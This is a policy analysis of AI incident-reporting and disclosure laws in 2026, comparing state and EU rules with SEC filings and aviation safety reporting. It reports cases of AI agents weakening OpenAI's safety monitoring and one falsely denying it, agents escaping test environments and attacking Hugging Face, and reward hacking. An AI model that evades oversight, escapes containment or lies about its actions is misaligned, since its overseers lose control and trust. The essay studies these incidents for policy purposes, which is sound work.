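None of the six incidents clearly had to be reported under California's law. The Australian prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. A data breach without physical injury falls outside the law's three harm-based categories. The visa applications and the police tip wasted officials' time, but no one has shown that either deceived Anthropic.

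The two monitoring cases come closest to the deception category. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Because the company itself decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, if it believes the benign explanation, it can conclude that the cases show no greater risk of catastrophe and file nothing.

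A legal deadline would have been most useful in the German wiki incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before researchers exposed it. The company explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. But nobody has shown that the agents did measurable damage, so no law clearly set a deadline. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI eventually filed a report with the European Commission, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to say when it had arrived.

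After the wiki story broke, OpenAI promised a framework for deciding which incidents to publish. It released six cases under that framework in mid-September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the last four as critical, although it had taken months to discover and disclose them. Most of the 19 disclosures were voluntary.

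OpenAI's long list doesn't show that its models behave worse than anyone else's. According to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by July that models had escaped containment, and Meta had done so by September. But The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. This is a good argument for a mandate if the mandate covers the incidents the quiet companies are having.

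### Models below the computing threshold

The laws have a second gap because all three states count a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

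The laws use the same number to define both the company and the model. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since Kaplan wrote "most" and a single training run above the threshold is enough, even an unfinished one. If so, it must still have a safety framework. But the framework only has to apply to its frontier models, and so do the other duties. For a model below the threshold, the company owes no transparency report on release and no summary of the risks of using it internally. (The California Legislature limited those summaries to risks from "internal use of its frontier models".)

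The duty to report incidents also doesn't apply to models below the threshold, because each of the four categories of incident concerns a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model just below the threshold helped someone kill a hundred people, its developer would not have to file a critical safety incident report, even if it also had a larger model that was fully covered. A company with no model above the threshold would have none of these duties.

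It is unclear how many Claude models this exempts. The laws also count computation used for later fine-tuning, so a model could be over the threshold if Kaplan's figures leave any of that out. Outsiders can't easily check, because the state laws don't require developers to publish the true number, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have typically been too high. When a company releases a powerful model without a transparency report, the public may not know whether the company broke the law or was never covered by it.

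Critics of the threshold have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that faster chips would eventually bring hobbyists within the law. Both can happen, because a fixed amount of computation gets cheaper every year and also produces a more capable model as training methods improve. The EU is less likely to miss capable models for now, because Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also designate models below it. The American states could similarly cover any model that meets either the computing threshold or a new one based on what the model can do. Someone would then have to test models near the boundary, which is harder than counting operations but more closely related to the danger.

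### Open models and deployed agents

Even if a model is above the threshold, its developer may never learn of an incident. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what happens. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting duties should therefore extend along the supply chain to the businesses that adapt a model and those that use it. Under the state laws, a hospital or bank that isn't a frontier developer has no duty to report harm its agent causes.

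Matias and Zhang also think that computing thresholds are a poor way to judge agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. They would instead judge an agent by how independently it acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By then people had downloaded agent tools in very large numbers. Matias and Zhang put the number of tools in the hundreds of thousands by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Their summary of New York's RAISE Act includes provisions, such as regular audits, from an earlier version of the bill, but their criticism of its scope applies equally to the final law.

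It would be hard to extend the present duties to everyone who uses an agent. A frontier developer has a legal department and knows that it is covered, while a small business might not recognise an incident or know which model it was using. It would be more practical to require businesses to report serious incidents to their model's supplier, and to require the supplier to pass those reports on. Open models may have no supplier in the ordinary sense, so businesses using them would need to report directly to the state, and officials would need a duty to read those reports.

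### What a wider net would catch

Three of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief concern which events the law covers and who investigates them. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes include near misses, that they cover incidents models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, and that independent investigators examine incidents and near misses that are serious enough.

Covering near misses would make the greatest difference to the state laws, because reporting would no longer have to wait for an injury. Voluntary federal guidance already defines near misses, and Merken and Scarcella mention a bill in Congress that would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight. The recommendation on internal use matters more in Europe, where Article 55 does not apply until a model reaches the market. The American definition already covers unreleased models, though a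 company could argue that the exception for evaluations applies.

Independent investigation would address the weakness of the METR and Redwood study, in which OpenAI chose the investigators and agreed on the limits of their work. An investigator with legal powers could have examined what happened in May. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, but Mission Local reports that members of Congress have had little success obtaining records from the company.

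GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and for rules on which data developers must preserve. Tracing might have helped Hugging Face, which spent days investigating an attack without knowing that it had come from OpenAI. It would also help speed up detection. If the agent's traffic had identified its operator, the Philadelphia police could have called Anthropic in July. GovAI's other recommendations, on safe harbours and on making sure companies fix what failed, concern what happens after an incident qualifies.

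The main objection to requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. The Reason Foundation praises the law's narrow scope because it lets states base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a reason to keep speculation out of the reports, but an agent that has escaped its test environment is a demonstrated risk, even if it hurt no one.

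A rough calculation suggests that the volume of reports would be manageable. OpenAI published 19 cases in about three months. If ten developers each reported at that rate, officials would receive 760 reports a year. If each report took a company 40 hours to prepare and an official 10 hours to read, companies would spend a total of $7.6 million a year, at the $250 an hour assumed earlier, and the state would need four or five full-time staff. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An American state would have to hire people with similar skills, and finding them may be harder than funding their positions.

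The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one incident. OpenAI says it works constantly against reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. If every blocked attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, 760 reports could become many thousands, and the few important ones would be hard to find. A law would also have to specify that 700 agents attacking one company count as a single incident. The federal guidance sets a reasonable limit by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

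Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send immediate notice of the few incidents that need an urgent response and cover the rest in periodic reports, which could combine and anonymise similar cases. They also suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report any problem it finds has a reason to look less carefully. Reporting to several governments need not multiply the work, since the California Legislature has allowed Cal OES to recognise federal reporting rules at least as strict as the state's own.

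Full investigations would take far more work than reports. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and wrote 91 pages on a period of less than three weeks. That level of effort makes sense for a few cases a year, and GovAI reserves it for the most serious ones. With investigations limited in this way, widening the definition looks worth the cost, which is small for companies of this size. The state would have received reports of most of the incidents in the table.

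### What the mandates have added

No official count of incidents is available yet. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary under SB 53 as due on 1 January 2027, with nothing filed so far. Incident reports are confidential, so companies may have sent some without the public knowing. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

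The only known official filings about these incidents are therefore OpenAI's two notifications to the EU, one about Hugging Face and one about the wiki, while the company published 19 cases itself. The public learned of neither incident from those filings. They may still have helped the Commission, which can fine a company for supplying incomplete information and told reporters that it was staying in close contact with OpenAI. A blog post gives a regulator no such power to demand missing details. In the United States, there is no public evidence that a mandate has revealed any incident that voluntary disclosure, journalists or victims had not.

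The laws may have encouraged some of the voluntary disclosures, because a company that expects stricter rules has a reason to look open. This effect can't be measured from the published cases.

California's first summary could also mislead legislators if it records no critical safety incidents for 2026. They might conclude that the year was uneventful, even though the Governor has cited dozens of escapes from test environments. In the earlier worked example, a legislator who took silence as proof of safety did worse than one who received no reports. Cal OES could reduce that risk by printing the legal threshold next to the count and listing the publicly known incidents that fell below it.

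## Do published disclosures say anything useful?

Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders have to judge a frontier developer mainly by its safety framework and transparency reports. These documents are useful only if they contain information that readers couldn't have guessed. Disclosure laws in other fields have often failed to produce such information, though some have done better than their critics expected.

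### How a disclosure duty produces boilerplate

A company can publish boilerplate without bad intentions, because its lawyers check drafts for sentences that a prosecutor could later quote. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so promising that outsiders will test every model for four weeks creates a legal risk that the company can almost entirely avoid by promising to "seek outside input where appropriate" instead.

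Suppose a company has a 10% chance of breaking the precise promise in a given year, the state detects half of all breaches, and the fine is the maximum of $1 million. The promise then costs the company 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000 a year in expected fines, and a breach could also damage its reputation. The vague promise carries neither risk, so the company has little reason to be precise unless customers, employees or officials reward it. If the state never checks, the precise promise leads to no fines either, but the company can ignore it. A penalty for broken promises therefore works best when officials check for breaches and the law requires a minimum level of detail.

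Companies also copy each other, because wording that a regulator has already accepted from a competitor looks safe. Their frameworks share the same headings when a statute lists the topics to cover. The laws may also require little that is new. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the state bills that became law mostly mirror existing industry practice. A company can comply with such a law by reissuing old documents, which is compliance theatre if nobody learns anything or behaves differently as a result.

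### Would the text differ if the facts did?

One test for boilerplate is whether the company would have written something else if the facts had been different. Suppose 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would publish this invented sentence, "We rigorously assess our models and continually improve our safeguards." A reader who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should, after reading it, raise the chance that the company is careful from 50% to only about 51%. If just 20% of careless companies could publish the sentence, perhaps because an auditor would contradict the rest, the reader should raise that chance to about 83%.

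A safety framework needs a slightly different version of the test because it consists mostly of conditional promises. Its wording stays the same while the models change, so the test is whether a change in the models would make the company do or announce something different.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, rates a model as "high" risk in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The framework then calls for special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first model to reach the "high" category. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that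 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards.

The published risk category was informative, because a more dangerous model received a different label and the public found out. The passage on safeguards was less informative. OpenAI denied any violation, called its own wording "ambiguous", and explained that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, relying on proxy tests and internal experts, but it has also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. So on OpenAI's reading, a model could have the dangerous ability and the company might still conclude in good faith that it owed no extra safeguards.

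Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. If the framework had contained only boilerplate, the Midas Project would have had no specific promise to point to, and this dispute would not have happened.

### Risk factors in company filings

Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required most listed companies to describe in their annual reports the main factors that make their shares risky. A company that leaves out a risk can be sued if that risk later materialises, while adding one takes a few lines of text. Critics therefore expected long lists of risks that any company could face.

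John Campbell and four co-authors tested this in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) by counting risk-related words in the new sections and sorting them by type, such as legal or tax risk. On average, riskier companies wrote more, and companies gave more of the space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. Investors also seemed to use the information, since share prices and trading reflected the disclosures.

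Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They used software to sort the text into 150 topics, and three of these accounted for almost all of the growth: risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets at market prices. New legal requirements explained most of the growth. Over the same period the reports became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read, and companies reused more text from the previous year's report.

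Both results can be right, because a document can be mostly filler and still contain information. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each company's filings from 1995 to 2014 with its own earlier ones and found information in the changes. Companies that changed their wording went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies than companies that left it alone. An investor who bought shares in the "non-changers" and bet against the "changers" could have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, after adjusting for risk. The largest returns came from changes to the risk factors. Prices barely moved on the day of the filing, so most investors missed the changes.

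Copied text therefore makes any change stand out, and a lawyer who adds a new warning to an otherwise unchanged document usually has a reason. But someone has to compare the documents, and for two decades professional investors mostly didn't do so, even with money at stake.

Disclosures are also more useful when they are specific. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, counted the names, places, dates and amounts in companies' risk factors. When filings had more of these details, the market reacted more strongly and analysts could assess the company's risk better. In 2020 the SEC told companies to put risks that could apply to any business at the end of the risk-factor section, under a separate heading, and to add a summary if the section exceeded 15 pages.

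AI developers' disclosures may be less informative than these SEC filings. SEC staff review annual reports and shareholders can sue over misleading ones, whereas only the state governments can enforce the frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois. Researchers can also find patterns across the filings of thousands of listed companies, even when each company's text looks meaningless by itself, but they can't do this with a handful of AI laboratories.

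### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish exact information, but few officials check for it. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The summary must include an "impact ratio" that compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so it would be hard to fill with boilerplate.

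For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and notices required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially helps or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

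The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible agency had received two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, three-quarters never reached the right agency.

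A frontier law should be easier to enforce, because it applies to far fewer companies and officials can ask each of them for its framework. But the public faces a similar difficulty with models that may fall below the computing threshold. Enforcement is also mostly passive so far. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and so depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's annual audits will fill part of that gap from 2028, but an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its framework will still be able to conclude little if the framework is vague.

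### Who is supposed to use the information?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the general case against disclosure mandates in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that a mandate works only if legislators identify the right information, companies explain it clearly, and ordinary people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each step is difficult, and if there were five such steps and each succeeded 70% of the time, all five would succeed about 17% of the time. People also receive so many disclosures that each new one gets less attention. In Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view, legislators keep passing mandates because a disclosure rule looks like action and costs the government very little.

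"The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" is about disclosures to people who face unfamiliar and complicated decisions, such as mortgage borrowers and patients. Hardly any members of the public will read a safety framework, but specialists do, and one attentive reader can inform many others. The Midas Project's accusation, for example, reached the public through a business magazine. Fewer steps therefore have to succeed for a frontier developer's disclosure to be useful, although they depend on a small number of poorly paid readers.

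Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already offered an answer to this kind of pessimism in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They compared a range of transparency policies and concluded that disclosure works when it fits into choices people already make, and when companies notice those choices and respond. Their best-known example of success is Los Angeles County's rule that restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window. Diners see the grade while deciding where to eat, and a restaurant with a C loses customers. Fung, Graham and Weil were much more critical of the American government's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which gave people almost nothing to act on.

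Even the evidence from restaurant hygiene grades is weaker than it once seemed. An influential early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that a salmonella outbreak before the policy had inflated the earlier figures, and they found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

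For AI, the argument of Fung and his co-authors depends on finding people whose choices disclosure would change. Customers are unlikely to change theirs, because a business choosing a model for customer service gains little from a lower risk of catastrophe when nearly all of the damage would fall on other people. Legislators, insurers, journalists and prospective employees are more likely to, because some of them already make decisions that depend on how careful a laboratory is.

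### What AI companies publish

The most systematic measure of AI companies' openness is an annual index that scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages of the people who label their training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average score of 37 out of 100 in October 2023 and 58 six months later. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), reports an average of 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and what happens once people start using their models.

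The 18-point fall exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covered 13 companies, some for the first time, and made several indicators stricter so that companies would earn credit only for useful information. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information instead of searching for it themselves. Comparing companies within a single year is more reliable, and suggests that a developer can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

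The 2025 scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they are only a baseline for judging the law. Future scores may barely reflect it, because the state laws don't require developers to publish most of what the index measures, and they require some of the most interesting material to be sent to officials. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that also reviewed 13 organisations, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors".

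*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would tolerate or named a capability that would make them pause development. A company that adopted all the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks considerably by copying from one another, if they copied the most specific passages instead of the safest ones.

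These frameworks were mostly voluntary documents from before SB 53. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), on Stanford Law School's website, rates the law itself only "partial or vague" on ten principles, arguing that it produces "disclosure of intent" and not verified compliance. The principles come from the analysis's own scoring scheme, but the distinction is fair, because a framework describes what a company plans to do and readers need other evidence to find out whether the company did it.

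### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's periodic risk reports are among the most detailed disclosures any AI developer has made, and outsiders have checked several parts of them. Anthropic publishes them under its own safety policy, and they go well beyond the summary that SB 53 requires. They therefore show how informative a disclosure can be, but not what the law has achieved.

Anthropic's first report, in February 2026, concluded that there was a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluator METR said it did not think the report supported this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all given the same answer, up to about one in six of the whole staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence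 level. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had come out since the report. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more positive, and judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

The second report, published in August, went beyond boilerplate in several places. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also admitted that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in its work with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that 133 million exchanges went unfiltered and that the company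 revised its February verdict as a result. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment argument into eight separate claims, so critics can say exactly which one is wrong. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this one contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company "did not have to disclose".

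The report was much less informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because the company's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for such acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR received. The public report described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

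The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it fails the test because Anthropic could have written the same words if the factor had been 1.3, which would have had very different implications for how soon AI might take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a stronger claim about the situation in the autumn, that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from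 future models and its overall rate of progress.

Nobody outside the company could have found the gap between the two versions without access to the private one. Anthropic deserves credit for voluntarily giving METR that access and letting it publish an unflattering result. But Anthropic also set the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review in October, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that in November the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

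### Dull text as an enforceable promise

A published framework may restrain the company that wrote it even if readers learn nothing from it, because the company can be penalized for breaking it. For example, readers learn little from "We will test each model for cyber capabilities before release," since most laboratories could write that. But if a laboratory makes this commitment and later skips the test to beat a competitor, the state has grounds to seek a penalty.

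Very few people read privacy policies, but since the late 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission has treated breaking one as a deceptive business practice. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating an earlier order that had settled charges of misleading users about their privacy. The policies were useful mostly to the regulator. They also became long and permissive, as one would expect when companies know that a regulator may enforce every sentence.

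Frontier developers face smaller penalties than that. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it can apply to, so the embarrassment of a public breach may matter more than the money. Developers can also revise their promises. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 lets a company adopt any plan it likes, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. A company might revise a threshold because knowledge has improved, or because it is about to cross the old one. The duty to publish a justification with each material change is therefore one of the more useful parts of these laws.

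California has not yet shown how strictly it will hold developers to their frameworks. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. It did open a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and it subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Because the case began with a breach that was already widely known, it is little evidence of whether officials would notice a company quietly departing from its framework.

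### How to tell informative disclosure from empty disclosure

Legislators can make disclosures more informative by asking companies questions whose answers depend on the facts. The examples below are invented, except the last, which is based on Anthropic's August report.

| Wording that would suit almost any company | Wording that depends on the facts |
|---|---|
| We work with outside experts | This evaluator had the model for 12 days, could not see its reasoning, and disagreed with us on two points |
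| We may pause development if risks become unacceptable | We will stop training if a model passes this test, and the current model scored 40% of the passing mark |
| We have updated our framework | We raised this threshold in June, and under the old one our newest model would have needed more safeguards |
| AI speeds up our research, but not yet by a factor of 2 | Our best estimate is just under 2, and it is plausible that the true figure is higher |

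The wording on the right would be hard to fake if someone else could check it. New York City's experience suggests that without such a check, even a precise requirement may produce very little. An evaluator that compares the public document with the private one, as METR did, can catch statements that are true but unhelpful. A law could require this comparison for large developers and bar them from vetoing the result.

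Better evidence on whether the current mandates work should soon be available. Researchers could use the method of *Lazy Prices* to compare safety frameworks from before and after the incidents of summer 2026. If OpenAI's framework describes containment and monitoring the same way it did in the spring, that would be a strong sign of boilerplate. Researchers could also remove the names from several companies' frameworks and ask specialists to match each one to a confidential description of what the company actually does. If the specialists did no better than chance, that would suggest that even experts cannot learn from the frameworks how the companies differ.

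The hardest test of disclosures is whether they predict incidents. Someone could rank the large developers today by the quality of their disclosures, then see which have the most serious incidents over the next two years. With five companies, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 tries, but a fairly good match would prove little. The comparison would also be valid only if every company reported its incidents equally candidly, and a company that describes its safeguards honestly may be more likely to admit when they fail.

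## Does fear of liability silence reporters?

A company that admits a failure may have to answer for it in court. A useful incident report explains what went wrong, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts, to prove what the company knew and when. Thierer told Bloomberg Government that reporting to a national incident database could lead to litigation, and that the proposal would then be unlikely to succeed.

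A company that fears liability can still limit what it discloses when the law requires it to report. It can give the vaguest description that is still true, decide that a borderline event doesn't qualify, or avoid looking closely at the event.

In a hypothetical case, a company would owe $100 million in damages if the victims of an incident proved their case. They have a 30% chance of proving it if the company says nothing and a 50% chance if it files a candid report. Filing then costs the company $50 million on average. Silence costs 30% of $101 million, or about $30 million, even if California adds its maximum fine of $1 million whenever the victims prove their case. The fine would have to exceed about $67 million for filing to cost less.

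The state could instead bar plaintiffs from using the report, so that filing no longer improved their chances of winning, or it could get better at finding concealed incidents. If victims had a 50% chance of winning when the company stayed silent, filing would be slightly cheaper for the company than silence, even without any protection.

### Four kinds of protection

Confidentiality limits who may see a report, but a court may still be able to order the company to hand over its own copy. Legal privilege prevents that, and usually also keeps the report out of a trial. Immunity protects the reporter from a penalty. Anonymity hides the reporter's identity, so even an official who reads the report doesn't know whom to punish.

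Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes two forms of immunity. "Use immunity" stops an authority from using a report against the person who filed it, but the authority can still act on evidence from elsewhere. "Transactional immunity" waives the penalty for the event itself. If a driver reported running a red light, a police officer who saw it happen could still ticket the driver under use immunity, but not under transactional immunity.

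### How American aviation protects reporters

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive most penalties. Pilots and controllers didn't trust it. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) traces some of this distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research on aviation but can't punish anyone, to receive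 the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers and others in aviation send NASA reports on a form with a detachable strip that identifies the sender. NASA's staff first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover, and forward them with the names attached to the Justice Department or accident investigators. For every other report, an expert may telephone the sender for more detail, then returns the strip to the sender and deletes the names of people, companies and aircraft from the report. In 1980 NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours and destroyed the original form after 45 days, so it had no names left to give anyone.

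If the FAA later accuses the sender of breaking a rule, the returned strip can help prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine the sender or suspend their licence. This waiver covers only inadvertent violations that involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and only people whom the FAA hasn't found in violation during the previous five years.

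A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, again except for crimes and accidents. Reynard, who directed the system, considered this use immunity essential but thought a reporting system could conceivably start without the waiver.

### What happened when the rules changed

Aviation authorities have both added and removed protection from punishment for people who report incidents. If fear of punishment keeps people silent, reports should have increased when the authorities added protection and fallen when they removed it.

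The most dramatic example is poorly documented. The FAA believed that many people didn't report near collisions before 1968 because they feared enforcement. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) describes full immunity for everyone involved in a reported near collision. Eisenbraun writes that reports "fell dramatically" once the FAA revoked immunity, and that the agency then abandoned the programme. But he gives no counts, and his account comes from a 1979 hearing at which industry witnesses were defending immunity. He also dates the revocation to about a year after the programme began, whereas the FAA's circular had extended immunity through 1971.

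An older scheme ended for a different reason. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board promised confidentiality and use immunity to pilots who reported near collisions. The Board dropped the scheme three years later because new reports only repeated what it already knew, according to the Federal Aviation Agency's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959).

*NASA aviation safety reporting system* records 1,464 reports in the first three months after reporting moved from the FAA to NASA, and Eisenbraun puts the increase over the FAA's own programme at about tenfold. He treats this as evidence for immunity, but the FAA had already been offering a similar waiver. The difference was that an agency with no power to punish now read the reports and removed the names. Pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, which may explain part of the increase.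 Even so, reporters seem to have cared at least as much about who received their reports as about the formal penalty.

In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said that his agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to pursue another 116 because of the waiver. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the programme, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA in time, and he blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, the waiver protected only the person who filed the report, instead of everyone involved in the incident, and excluded people with an earlier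 violation.

Reports still rose roughly sixfold after immunity was weakened in 1979, from a little over 5,000 a year before the change to about 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The weaker immunity may even have inflated the count, as Eisenbraun had predicted, because two pilots from the same cockpit now each had to file a report to be safe.

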